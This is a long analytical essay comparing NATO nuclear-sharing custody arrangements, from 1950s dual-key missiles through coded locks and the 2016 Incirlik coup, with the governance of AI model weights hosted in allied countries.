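# NATO nuclear sharing and dual-key custody as a precedent for AI systems hosted in allied countries

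## What nuclear sharing and hosted AI are

Nuclear sharing is a NATO arrangement in which the United States keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in allied countries, and some of those countries train their own pilots to drop them in a war. The United States owns the bombs, and nobody may use one without its president's authorisation. According to NATO, the first American theatre nuclear weapons, which are meant for a regional battlefield and have a shorter range than strategic ones, arrived in Europe in September 1954. The number of American nuclear weapons there peaked at more than 7,000 in 1971, according to *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023). Roughly a hundred remain, all of one type.

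Hosted AI is a newer and less clearly defined idea than nuclear sharing. A company trains a powerful model in one country and runs it in a data centre in another, while the company or its government keeps control of the model. In both cases, a leader places a capability on the territory of a host. The leader is the state that owns the capability or whose firms and laws control it, and is usually the United States.

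### The bombs and the bases

The bomb is the B61-12, which has no engine. A fighter drops it and a steerable tail guides it down, though the older European jets cannot use the tail. Its yield options range from 0.3 to 50 kilotons, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

The United States and its allies don't disclose exact figures (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2021), so the public numbers are outside estimates. In *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate about 100 bombs at six bases in five countries. They give a separate figure only for Incirlik, so the figures below for the other bases are the team's estimates from 2023. The base figures add up to between 80 and 120 bombs.

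| Base | Host | Who would fly the bombs | Estimated bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel | Belgium | Belgian F-16s | 10–15 |
| Büchel | Germany | German Tornados | 10–15 |
| Ghedi | Italy | Italian Tornados | 10–15 |
| Volkel | Netherlands | Dutch F-35As | 10–15 |
| Aviano | Italy | US F-16s | 20–30 |
| Incirlik | Türkiye | US aircraft, or Turkish F-16s in a contingency | 20–30 |

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, gives a slightly higher estimate of 100 to 120 bombs at six or seven bases in five or six countries. The difference is one British base, discussed below. The same two researchers lead both counts, so the agreement between the counts on everything else is not independent confirmation.

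American airmen guard the bombs, including on airfields that the host country runs. At Kleine Brogel, a US Air Force unit, the 701st Munitions Support Squadron, secures and maintains them, and would hand them to the Belgian air force if ordered to. The bombs are stored in vaults under the floors of the aircraft shelters, and a lift brings them up. Each vault holds up to four. Kleine Brogel has eleven vaults, enough for 44 bombs, but holds an estimated 10 to 15, so counting shelters on a satellite photograph gives only the maximum number that could be there. The bombs also have coded locks, called permissive action links, and the United States keeps the codes.

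In peacetime, a Belgian or German nuclear squadron has the aircraft and the training but no bombs. These squadrons practise without live weapons in Steadfast Noon, an annual NATO exercise. The October 2026 exercise took place in Italy with 17 nations, according to Forces News in *Unity and resolve*. Germany sent three Tornados to Aviano for it, the Lithuanian news site Lrytas reported in *NATO pradėjo kasmetines branduolines pratybas, kuriose dalyvauja 17 šalių pajėgos* (2026).

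### What officials have confirmed

NATO and the United States have officially confirmed that American B61 bombs are in Europe, but not where they are or how many there are, although Europe's defence press covers the subject widely. In a February 2022 factsheet, NATO confirmed that the United States had placed a "limited number" of B61s at "certain locations in Europe", under American custody and control. In January 2025 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that builds the warheads, added that the B61-12s were "fully forward deployed".

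Kristensen and his co-authors base their estimates on budget documents, declassified papers, commercial satellite images and private conversations with officials, and they are relatively confident in their American figures. Their list of bases is probably more reliable than their count of bombs, because satellite images can show new double fences, loading pads for C-17 transport aircraft and buildings for the vault-maintenance trucks, but not bombs inside closed vaults.

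RAF Lakenheath, in eastern England, shows the limits of such evidence. The base is nominally British but houses a US fighter wing, and the United States stored nuclear bombs there until about 2007. The newsletter author walberque, in *Yes, US nuclear weapons have returned to RAF Lakenheath*, argues that American aircraft brought back an unknown number of B61-12s between 15 and 18 July 2025, and that Washington deliberately made the flights easy to track. Kristensen and colleagues agree that the flight patterns point to a likely shipment, but doubt that the aircraft carried bombs, because the base was not ready to store them. McDowall and Kristensen (2026), in *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, use new satellite images to show that a security fence around 22 aircraft shelters was still unfinished in November 2026.

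A half-built fence makes routine storage less likely, but a small number of bombs could still be there under temporary guard. If so, the estimate for Europe rises by about 20, to 120. Talks on further host countries were also under way in 2026, though an unnamed source said no agreement was imminent (Höller, 2026, *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*).

### Stationing, sharing and owning

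People use "nuclear sharing" for almost any American bomb in Europe, so the term covers three arrangements that give the host country very different amounts of power. Italy has two of them.

The United States keeps bombs at Aviano for its own use, and American crews would load them onto American F-16s. Italy provides the site and permission, but no Italian pilot would help deliver the bombs. A host country can still limit what the United States does by withholding some permissions. Türkiye lets the United States store bombs at Incirlik but not permanently base the aircraft that would carry them, so in a crisis American jets would have to fly in and collect the bombs, or someone would have to ship them out.

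At Ghedi, Italy shares the delivery task, with Italian aircraft and pilots assigned to carry American bombs. Kristensen and colleagues reserve the term "nuclear sharing" for this kind of arrangement, in which a nuclear-armed state lets a country without nuclear weapons operate launchers for its weapons in wartime. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands have this role as a standing task, while Greece and Türkiye have it as a contingency. Greece has no bombs on its soil, so a state can host bombs or share the delivery task without doing both. NATO is careful about the term, and its factsheet describes the sharing of a mission and of political responsibility but says this "is not the sharing of nuclear weapons."

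The arrangement at Ghedi resembles what strategists call dual-key control, in which a weapon works only if both states act, because the United States can withhold the bomb and Italy can withhold the aircraft. The resemblance is imperfect because keeping an Italian Tornado on the ground does not stop the United States from sending its own bomber from elsewhere.

Some NATO members would support a nuclear mission without carrying the bombs themselves. Finland and Sweden, which have no American nuclear weapons on their territory, flew conventional combat aircraft in support of the nuclear mission during the October 2025 exercise. Such supporting roles are largely why 17 nations can take part in Steadfast Noon when only a handful have aircraft that can carry the bomb.

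Owning nuclear weapons is fundamentally different from hosting them, because a state that owns them can launch them on its own authority, as France and Britain can. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the United States from creating another such state by handing over warheads.

Britain is hard to classify because all three arrangements may soon exist there. Any American bombs at RAF Lakenheath would be for American aircraft. The British government also plans to buy 12 F-35As, base them at RAF Marham and join the sharing mission in the 2030s, presumably with American bombs. British submarines carry British warheads, thought to be a modified American design, on missiles drawn from a pool shared with the US Navy. Britain owns these warheads and decides whether to fire them, but it depends a good deal on the United States for parts, designs and maintenance.

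Russia says that it, too, has placed nuclear weapons in an allied country, Belarus, and trained Belarusian forces to use the delivery systems, although Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence, as of January 2026, that the warheads are there. The Soviet collapse in 1991 is a more instructive case. It left more than 6,000 nuclear weapons in what had become other countries, chiefly Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, without anyone having decided to give those states an arsenal. The last of the weapons went back to Russia in November 1996.

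### Weights, and the ways to supply a model

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this process for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The program that uses the finished weights is short and fairly standard by comparison, so anyone who can read the weights can copy the model and run it.

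Unlike a nuclear bomb, a leading AI model costs a fortune to make but very little to copy. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary consumer drive.

Inference means running a trained model. The chips take a user's question, combine it with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produce the answer piece by piece. This doesn't change the weights, but every answer uses chip time and electricity. The chips must also hold the weights while they work, so anyone who runs a model in a building that somebody else controls has to put the weights in that building.

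A provider can give a foreign state access to a model in several ways. One is API access, in which the state's ministries and companies send requests over a network to the provider's own machines and receive answers. An API, or application programming interface, is the agreed format for these requests. The weights stay with the provider, who can change the model, limit it or close the account. The nuclear counterpart is an American missile submarine or silo that protects an ally with no weapons on the ally's soil.

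In a hosted deployment, the model runs in a data centre inside the host country, while the provider or the leader keeps control of the weights. Sensitive data can then stay in the country, and the data centre is subject to the host's police and courts and depends on its electricity grid. The weights are physically in the host country, much as the bombs at Volkel are, but the host is not supposed to be able to take them.

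The difference between Aviano and Ghedi also applies to hosted AI. An American company may build a data centre abroad because land and power are cheap there, and use it to serve customers elsewhere. Or it may reserve part of the capacity for the host's own government, hospitals and armed forces. Both are hosting, but in the first case the host receives only a building and some tax revenue.

Weight transfer gives the host a usable copy of the model's weights. The provider can then stop sending updates or go to court, but it cannot reliably withdraw the model, because the copy will keep working. Developers who release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, transfer them to the whole world at once. Weight transfer is the closest equivalent to giving a state its own nuclear weapon, except that the state can copy the weights as many times as its storage allows.

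### What "sovereign AI" can mean

Governments and vendors apply the term "sovereign AI" to projects across nearly the whole range just described. In its weakest sense, it means data residency, where citizens' records are stored in the country but the model that reads them belongs to a foreign company and may even run abroad. A somewhat stronger version is hosted deployment, where the foreign model runs on local chips. The host may also insist on owning the data centre and staffing it with its own citizens. In a stronger version still, a government downloads an open-weight model, adapts it to the national language and law, and runs it without needing anyone's permission. In the strongest version, a state or a domestic company trains a model from scratch, most likely on imported chips, and holds the weights itself.

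These arrangements differ in what the country would keep if the leader ordered its companies to stop serving it. With data residency alone, the country keeps its files but loses the model. With hosted deployment, it keeps the chips, but whether the model still runs depends on who holds the keys. With its own copy of the weights, it keeps a working model that slowly falls behind newer ones. A country that trained its own model can keep improving it for as long as its chips last. The same label is used for all four cases, so it is not very informative unless the reader knows who holds the weights and who can switch the model off.

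### The question

An alliance leader that places a powerful capability on another state's soil faces a tension between keeping control of it and reassuring the host. The host has reason to doubt the leader's promise if the leader can withhold the capability when the host needs it, but a leader that cannot withhold it has given up control. NATO has faced this tension for some seventy years, with weapons that no one has fired. A hosted AI model would be in use every day, and its host would notice a refusal within minutes.

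NATO nuclear sharing has four separate parts, and hosted AI would need some version of each. Possession covers who physically holds and guards the bombs or the model weights, and who controls access to them. The technical lock is whatever stops someone who obtains them from using them, which is a code for the bombs and would have to be some mixture of encryption and hardware for a model. The decision to use covers who gives the order, who can refuse, and whom the leader must consult first. In NATO, this consultation happens in the Nuclear Planning Group. The legal justification is the argument that the arrangement is permissible, which for the bombs depends on what the Non-Proliferation Treaty means by "transfer" and "control".

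## How US custody failed in practice and was rebuilt with locks

Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids any foreign government to possess an American nuclear weapon, and NATO had to design nuclear sharing around that ban. By 1960 practice had drifted far from the law. Allied squadrons kept aircraft ready for take-off with live American bombs attached, and an American guard was the main safeguard. The coded locks on today's bombs are largely the result of Congress finding out.

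### What the law allowed

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the bombs to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the armed forces spent much of the next 13 years trying to get them. Officers argued that crews who would use a bomb in a war had to handle it in peacetime, and that a bomb stored by another agency might arrive too late. They gained custody in stages. In February 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower gave the Department of Defense the last of the deployed weapons, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once-secret official history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

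The custody rules were strict enough to exclude even some American troops. In the 1960s the National Guard manned more than half of the air-defence units in the continental United States, some of which had nuclear-tipped Nike Hercules missiles. Guardsmen were not employees of the Department of Defense, so they could not have custody of the warheads. A separate federal detachment at each site controlled the arming plug, a removable part without which the warhead could not detonate. This arrangement was still in place in 1969.

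Congress made exceptions for allies. The 1954 act let the Department of Defense give them classified information for planning, training and defence against nuclear attack. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the administration asked for wider exceptions, and amendments in 1958 allowed it to send allies the non-nuclear parts of weapons. Congress kept the power to block each new military agreement within 60 days. Defence officials also assured Congress that the nuclear parts would stay separate from the aircraft or missile that would carry them.

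The United States gave an ally information to train with, helped it acquire suitable aircraft or missiles, and stored warheads nearby under American guard. Officials called this a program of cooperation. A stockpile agreement between the two governments covered costs, custody and release, while the two air forces or armies settled details such as barracks and access roads between themselves. A separate agreement for cooperation covered the classified information, and this was the one Congress had a right to review.

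Some early deals were informal. The British and American air force chiefs arranged the first storage buildings in Britain orally in 1947, and Winston Churchill later gave his approval orally too.

NATO nuclear sharing came to depend on the word "custody", which appears nowhere in the act. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, seems to have introduced it in December 1957, when he offered NATO warheads "under U.S. custody". NATO's military headquarters defined it as enough control that an ally would need "an act of force" to get at a weapon without permission. Nobody specified how much force, so the definition covered a bunker guarded by a platoon and, arguably, a weapon guarded by one airman with a rifle.

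### What Eisenhower wanted

Eisenhower appears to have wanted the allies to be able to use the weapons while the United States kept nominal possession. In July 1957 Dulles disclosed that the United States was "studying" whether to transfer custody of the European stockpile to NATO. On 3 February 1960 a reporter asked Eisenhower whether the United States should give nuclear weapons to its allies, and he answered that it should not deny them what its enemies already had.

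Senator Clinton Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw nuclear weapons. He felt obliged to issue a statement the same afternoon, which Ramey describes as fairly restrained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. Anderson pointed out that officials had repeatedly promised in 1958 that no complete weapon would leave American custody.

Eisenhower's Department of Defense held that allied forces should be able to keep essentially the same readiness as American ones, which is hard to achieve when warheads are stored separately. Anderson then drafted a law that would have openly permitted "joint possession" if Congress approved each arrangement. The administration resisted any such law because it would limit American freedom of action. Three days before he left office, Eisenhower sent Congress a new agreement for nuclear cooperation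 with Italy, although the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had asked him to hold it back. The committee took up the agreement in March 1961, after John Kennedy had become president.

Much of the loosening seems to have come from below the president, and none of this amounts to an order from Eisenhower to make American custody nominal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the American general who commands NATO's forces in Europe approved most of the alert arrangements without specific approval from the secretary of defence, reasoning that these fitted the policy of December 1957. Eisenhower personally signed each authorisation to deploy weapons and saw the numbers, but it is less clear how closely he followed what happened at the airfields afterwards.

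### Two keys for Thor and Jupiter

The best-documented attempt at shared physical control was the deployment of Thor missiles in Britain. Under an agreement of 22 February 1958, the United States supplied the Royal Air Force with 60 Thors, and the two governments would decide jointly whether to launch them. Each missile had a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead, roughly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. British crews ran the missiles, while American officers kept the warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American detachment at Feltwell, home of the first operational squadron, also maintained the warheads, handled American release orders, ran its own communications and trained the British.

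Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, reconstruct how a launch would have worked. Orders would have travelled down two channels, one from the Air Ministry in London through RAF Bomber Command and the other from the US Strategic Air Command. At the site, the crew would have checked the equipment and targeting data, begun the countdown, rolled back the shelter, raised the missile upright and loaded the fuel. They would then have switched the missile to its own power supply and topped up the liquid oxygen. Once the authenticated codes had arrived, a British officer would have turned a key to start the launch and an American officer would have turned another to arm the warhead. The sequence took about 15 minutes, and the crew could pause it with eight minutes or two minutes to go.

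On paper, the Thor missiles were under dual-key control in the strict sense, because a British crew acting alone could fire only an unarmed missile and an American acting alone could arm a warhead but not launch it. Planners first intended to keep the warheads in American stores, which would have been fairly secure but would have made the missiles very slow to prepare. Crews would have needed 57 hours to get the missiles ready with the warheads at Lakenheath, and 24 hours with the warheads at the main Thor bases. British intelligence expected about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack.

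The RAF wanted the warheads on the missiles permanently. So did Senator Stuart Symington, who thought the planned readiness inadequate and threatened to complain to Congress. In May 1960 the two sides fitted the warheads, although the Pentagon had promised to keep them apart from the missiles. From then on, American custody of a megaton warhead on a British-operated missile depended on one American-held key. One objection put to Christian Herter, Dulles's successor as secretary of state, was that Britain also held a key and so "likewise can claim exclusive custody".

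The keys themselves were not very secure. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then fixed the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual-key system was "a game we all played", apparently to report the weaknesses.

Twigge and Scott conclude that a British crew could perhaps have armed a missile without permission in a crisis, though they found no sign that anyone considered it. They think it almost inconceivable that the United States could have overridden the British veto, since only one American took part in the launch. The agreement gave the two countries equal vetoes, but Britain's was harder to override in practice because the host country supplied nearly all the people at the launch site.

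Italy took 30 Jupiter missiles and Turkey took 15. They came under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, whereas the US and British governments jointly controlled the Thor missiles. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the Turkish arrangements cumbersome because Turkey would own the missiles and the United States would own the warheads. An American custodian held one of the two keys on the launch panel, and an officer of the allied unit held the other.

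The Pentagon maintained that this was full American possession because the custodian could always stop a launch and the host government had agreed to the rules. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) was less confident when it looked back in 1978, writing that custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and his senior officials worried a good deal about unauthorised use of the Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

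### Bombs on alert aircraft

Under the Pentagon's rule, American custodians were to keep some essential part of a weapon separate unless this would slow the response too much. For the fastest weapons, they usually kept no part separate because speed took priority.

| Weapon in allied service | What the American custodian held before release |
|---|---|
| Honest John and Corporal, short-range missiles | The nuclear capsule or arming plug, kept apart even when the warhead was on the missile |
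| Nike Hercules, air-defence missile | The arming plug, the motor igniters and the firing console |
| Thor and Jupiter, intermediate-range missiles | One of the two launch keys |
| Fighter-bombers on alert | The loaded aircraft itself, under guard |

US custody was weakest for the fighter-bombers. In January 1960 NATO's commander in Europe decided to put allied strike aircraft on quick reaction alert, and the procedures took effect that July. At first he let the squadrons he trusted keep two aircraft each at 15 minutes' notice. By 1962 the normal number was four. Until he released the weapons, the pilots were not to take off and an American custodian had to keep the bombs under control. But Kristensen and colleagues note that in some cases the allies could have launched the weapons on their own, particularly those on the alert aircraft.

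Officials and legislators disagreed about when American custody ended. Anderson thought that loading a bomb onto an allied aircraft already created joint custody, so Congress would have to change the law. Representative Chet Holifield, also of the Joint Committee, was willing to accept a loaded aircraft under guard on the ground, which he thought almost as good as a soldier guarding a storage bunker. He thought custody ended at takeoff, and he did not believe the president could constitutionally allow that before fighting had started. The State and Defense Departments replied that the president could let the aircraft take off with their bombs once an attack was imminent.

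Holifield's distinction is attractive in law but doesn't help much in practice. A guard can stop a thief more easily than he can stop the pilot who is supposed to fly the aircraft. If that pilot decides to take off without orders, the guard has only as long as it takes to start the engines and taxi, and he must be willing to shoot at an ally.

### What the inspectors found in 1960

In November and December 1960 Holifield took four colleagues to more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Senior committee staff and consultants from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories helped prepare their report. Holifield sent part of it to Kennedy on 15 February 1961. In his covering letter for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), he called the custody system then in use "fictional" and warned of accidental detonation as well as unauthorised use.

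The report accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. It found "serious doubt" that American custodians truly possessed the weapons on alert aircraft and missiles, as section 92 required. The committee had learned of the alert procedures only after commanders put them into effect.

The inspectors also found that officials had bypassed the approval process. Congress did not review the stockpile agreements, which covered weapons for allied use and mattered most in practice. The United States had concluded some of them with countries that had no agreement for cooperation. The classified information that Congress had authorised for training often did not reach the allied crews. The inspectors asked for the basic rules on custody to go into agreements that Congress would see.

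*N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a 1965 newspaper account, reported that the same inspection had found the American commander in Paris relying on Europe's commercial telephone system to control warheads with allied units in Italy and elsewhere. The inspectors wanted better protection against rifle fire, more staff trained to deal with nuclear accidents, and American means of evacuating the weapons in an emergency. They also wanted a permissive action link, or PAL, on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

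Earlier that year, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had asked two of its consultants, the weapons scientists Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into the idea of such a lock.

The committee was not neutral. Holifield had been warning about military control of nuclear weapons since 1954, and State Department officials thought the inspectors had found what many of them hoped to find. But later accounts largely support the findings. The Pentagon's own history describes "a decided lack of overall written policy guidance" and presents Kennedy's later orders as an attempt to bring order out of chaos. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes actual control of the weapons as sometimes ambiguous until Kennedy tightened the arrangements.

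### Kennedy's halt and the order for locks

Kennedy was already reviewing NATO strategy when the report reached him. Eisenhower had approved a large new round of deployments four days before leaving office, and in February 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission held it up so that Kennedy could consider it first. On 20 May Kennedy allowed the deployment of weapons for American forces but stopped any further deployment of weapons for allied forces until his advisers had finished their studies.

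The halt left weapons already with allied units in place. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, thought the halt could not last, because the United States had promised warheads for aircraft and missiles that the allies were buying. In March 1962 he told Kennedy that withholding the warheads would be extremely disruptive to the alliance. Kennedy agreed in April to resume deployments and ordered the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon to develop locks urgently. On 1 May his staff had to explain the change to Holifield and senior members of the Joint Committee, at a meeting recorded in *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962).

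Deployments therefore restarted when the new locks were expected but none was yet in place. Kennedy also kept the decision on later deployments for himself, and from October 1962 the Pentagon needed his approval in principle before it started a new program of cooperation. He reasoned that a program was hard to stop once begun, because if the United States trained a foreign squadron on a nuclear weapon, the ally would expect to receive the weapon.

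Kennedy ordered the locks themselves on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), usually known as NSAM 160. Attached to it was a short paper by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, which is still one of the clearest public explanations of what such a lock is for. Wiesner listed four possible purposes, each technically harder than the one before:

1. to stop a single disturbed individual from using a weapon;
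2. to satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or a battle;
4. to make sure that nobody could use a weapon after seizing it by force.

Existing precautions already gave some protection against an individual using a weapon without orders. Wiesner expected the new locks to prevent this decisively and to deter troops from doing the same in a crisis. He left the legal question to others. He did not promise that the locks would make a seized weapon useless, because that required another mechanism to destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed one.

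Wiesner offered Kennedy five versions of the programme. The cheapest would cost about $3 million and cover only the Jupiters and the allied aircraft on alert, where the danger was greatest. Kennedy chose the most expensive, at about $23 million, which covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American forces in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Wiesner expected the crews to finish fitting the locks by August 1964.

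Locking the American weapons too probably made the policy easier for allies to accept, because it did not single them out as untrustworthy. NSAM 160 directed the secretary of defence to consult the State Department about this kind of political problem. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

### What a lock can and cannot do

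In the first programme, engineers planned to fit many bombs and longer-range warheads with an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from arming until someone entered a preset number. For bombs they could not refit quickly, they put a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, and guards would keep the plug in a safe built to destroy its contents. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the most modern locks use codes of 6 or 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

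The security of the system depends on who holds the code. Wiesner pointed out that it could be a commander at any level. If the president's staff hold it, a thief at the airfield has nobody nearby to threaten. If the American officer beside the weapon holds it, the arrangement is close to the old one, with a combination lock instead of a key. Wiesner saw this flexibility as an advantage, because a president could hand out the codes in a crisis and make the weapons usable as quickly as in 1960. It also means that an outsider can tell little from the lock alone about who controls a weapon on a given day.

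Bruce Blair, an American nuclear security expert and former Minuteman missile launch officer, made the best-known criticism of the locks. Kristensen and colleagues repeat his account that the unlock code was "00000000" for about 15 years, apparently as an open secret, until officials activated the system properly in 1977. His story is good evidence that a military worried about speed will undermine a lock it dislikes, but it is about missiles in silos in the United States, so it is weak evidence about the bombs in Europe.

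Distance also worried people on the other side of the argument, because a Soviet attack might have destroyed communications before the code arrived, leaving the locked weapons useless. Wiesner answered that any system of control already needed a way to send the order to fire, and the same channel could carry the code. This was reasonable, but it made the channel essential. A squadron that lost contact with headquarters could no longer use its bombs on its own judgement if the code was held elsewhere.

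A lock mostly delays someone who seizes a weapon. They cannot simply load the bomb and detonate it, but they have its nuclear material and can study its construction for as long as they keep it. A small group of terrorists would probably get nowhere. A state with good engineers and several undisturbed months would be a more serious threat, and public sources do not establish how well the newest protections would hold up. The protection a lock gives therefore depends on whether the weapon can be recovered in time, and locks on model weights have the same limitation.

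### Vaults and American squadrons

The bombs in Europe are now kept in underground vaults rather than on alert aircraft, which has probably improved security as much as the codes have. A pilot can no longer take off with a bomb on impulse, because somebody first has to unlock the vault using dedicated command and communications software, raise the bomb, load it and enter the code. At Aviano, the United States installed 18 vaults in 1996, of which an estimated 11 are still active, behind a security perimeter dating from 2015.

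The American munitions support squadrons, such as the 701st at Kleine Brogel and the 704th at Ghedi, are in a much better position than the custodians of 1960, whom they succeeded, because they only have to withhold the weapon. The earlier custodians had to restrain allied crews who already had it on their aircraft.

The host country still provides the outer layer of security. In 1957 the Joint Chiefs planned for allies to build the storage sites and protect them from enemy forces, saboteurs and paramilitaries, while a smaller American contingent controlled access to the weapons. This saved the United States a great many soldiers, and it makes sense against outside attackers. But it leaves a gap if the threat comes from the host's own armed forces, since they guard the perimeter.

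### How the lock changed the bargain

Majnemer's *A Nuclear Veto* distinguishes positive control, the ability to cause a weapon to be used, from negative control, the ability to prevent its use. Under the Thor agreement, Britain and the United States each had negative control at the launch site, and neither was supposed to have positive control alone. Britain's veto was secure because British crews operated the missile, but the American veto depended on one officer and some imperfect wiring.

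With permissive action links (PALs), the American veto no longer depends on US personnel confronting an allied crew, because the bomb will not arm without a code that the crew does not have. The host countries received no equivalent code, so their veto is the power to refuse to fly. That power is real at Kleine Brogel, Volkel, Büchel and Ghedi, where the host's own pilots would have to take off, and a government can exercise it with a telephone call.

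But the host can only refuse its own part of the operation. As Majnemer points out, the United States can decline to release bombs to the host's air force and send its own aircraft to collect them, or fly the bombs out. To prevent this, the host would have to close its airspace or physically obstruct American forces on its territory, and it is unclear whether any host would. At Aviano, where American crews would fly the bombs from the start, obstruction is Italy's only physical veto.

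The lock also took away the allies' practical ability to use the weapons without American consent, which no agreement had formally given them. In 1960, a West German or Turkish government that doubted American promises could reason that if Soviet troops crossed the border and Washington hesitated, its own crews could probably still use the bombs, since only a few Americans stood in the way. This made the American guarantee more believable to the host, for the same reason that it alarmed Congress. Once the Americans held the code, the host had to rely on the American decision alone.

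Hosts also benefited from the locks, which made it much harder for a disturbed officer or a mutinous squadron in their own forces to start a nuclear war from their territory. They got more weapons too, because Washington was more willing to send bombs abroad once it expected to control them there. The arsenal in Europe kept growing for most of the decade after NSAM 160. Allies had lost practical control and wanted some other share in the decision, and the United States offered them several, including the Multilateral Force, which was later abandoned. Treaty law soon also governed how much "control" an ally could have.

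### Incirlik in July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow the government. Outside analysts usually estimate that Incirlik, an air base in southern Türkiye shared by Turkish and American forces, held about 50 American B61 nuclear bombs at the time. Turkish tanker aircraft from the base refuelled fighters flown by the rebels. After the coup failed, Turkish authorities closed the airspace around the base and cut off its outside electricity, and the Americans ran on generators for about a week. Police arrested the Turkish base commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, on suspicion of joining the plot.

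There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs. An attacker would have had to get past the inner fence, the American guards and the vaults, and would still have lacked the codes for the bombs. The United States had finished a new security perimeter around 21 aircraft shelters the year before. These layers were very likely enough against a coup that lasted one night. Under the alert arrangements of 1960, a mutinous commander would already have commanded the pilots and the aircraft loaded with bombs, and would have had to overpower an American custodian.

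The days after the coup were a harder test than the night of the coup. The delay a lock provides is useful only if somebody can recover the bombs in that time, which requires transport aircraft, an open runway and permission to fly. During the closure, all of these depended on the Turkish government. It had every reason to cooperate in the end, and it reopened the airspace fairly quickly. But a hostile government could have kept the base closed, leaving the American garrison to choose between waiting and fighting its way out of an allied country. The inspectors of 1960 had seen the same problem when they asked for American means of evacuation.

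The episode also showed that a host can affect the bombs without touching them. The American jets that would carry the Incirlik bombs are based elsewhere, so Türkiye can prevent both an evacuation and an attack by closing its airspace. It has no role in delivering these bombs that it could refuse, but it can make them unusable for as long as it is prepared to face the consequences with Washington.

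Andreasen, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Building a Safe, Secure, and Credible NATO Nuclear Posture*, wrote that terrorist attacks and political instability had cast doubt on old assumptions about security, and that planners should treat the stored bombs as targets for theft. In the study's foreword, Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, argued that returning the bombs to the United States would reduce this risk without weakening NATO's nuclear forces. The security case for removal is strong, since a bomb in the United States is not exposed to a Turkish coup. The political case is less strong, because removing the bombs from one host over doubts about its stability would publicly insult that host and might lead other hosts to question the American commitment to them.

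According to a 2019 press account that Kristensen and colleagues cite, the Pentagon reviewed plans to remove the bombs from Türkiye. In July 2023 senior US Air Force officers visited Incirlik to discuss its "surety mission", the military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control. The visit suggests that the bombs were still there.

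## Who decides on use, and what allies were given instead of control

With coded locks on the bombs, no ally could use one unless the United States agreed. From the early 1950s until the Cold War ended, NATO governments argued about who else had to agree, in what order, and how long that would take. They never fully resolved these questions, largely because Washington preferred to keep the answers vague.

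### From a request to a take-off

Suppose Russian troops are breaking through in the Baltic states and NATO's commanders want Belgian jets from Kleine Brogel to drop a B61 nuclear bomb. The current procedure for deciding on such a strike is secret, so any account of it has to combine NATO's short official description with what historians know of Cold War practice.

A decision to use nuclear weapons would probably begin with a request from NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who is always an American general, or from the government under attack. *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels, 2022), a history of how NATO planned to make nuclear decisions, cites 1982 testimony from General Bernard Rogers, who held that command at the time. Rogers would first have sent an early notification to get politicians thinking, then a warning that a request was coming, and then the request itself.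 The request would have gone simultaneously to NATO headquarters, every allied defence minister, and the United States and Britain as the nuclear powers.

The allies would then give their views. NATO says in its 2022 factsheet that a nuclear mission needs "explicit political approval" from the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), to which every ally except France belongs. The group decides by consensus, so in principle any member can block the mission.

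The factsheet also requires authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. This probably means that each leader authorises the use of their own country's weapons, which is how Simon Lunn describes it in his chapters of the study by Andreasen and colleagues, although read literally it would give London a veto over American bombs in Belgium.

If the president agreed, the order would travel down the American chain of command to the munitions squadron at Kleine Brogel, which would hand over the bomb. The handover and the unlocking need not happen together. Betts (2025) points out in *Nervous Allies and Trump* that the United States could put bombs on allied aircraft during an alert and still control their detonation through the locks.

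The Belgian government would then have to order its own crew to fly. NATO's supreme commander would direct the operation, but a host government must agree to the use of its aircraft. West Germany worried about this step in the 1960s and proposed that German forces get confirmation from Bonn before acting on the supreme commander's orders.

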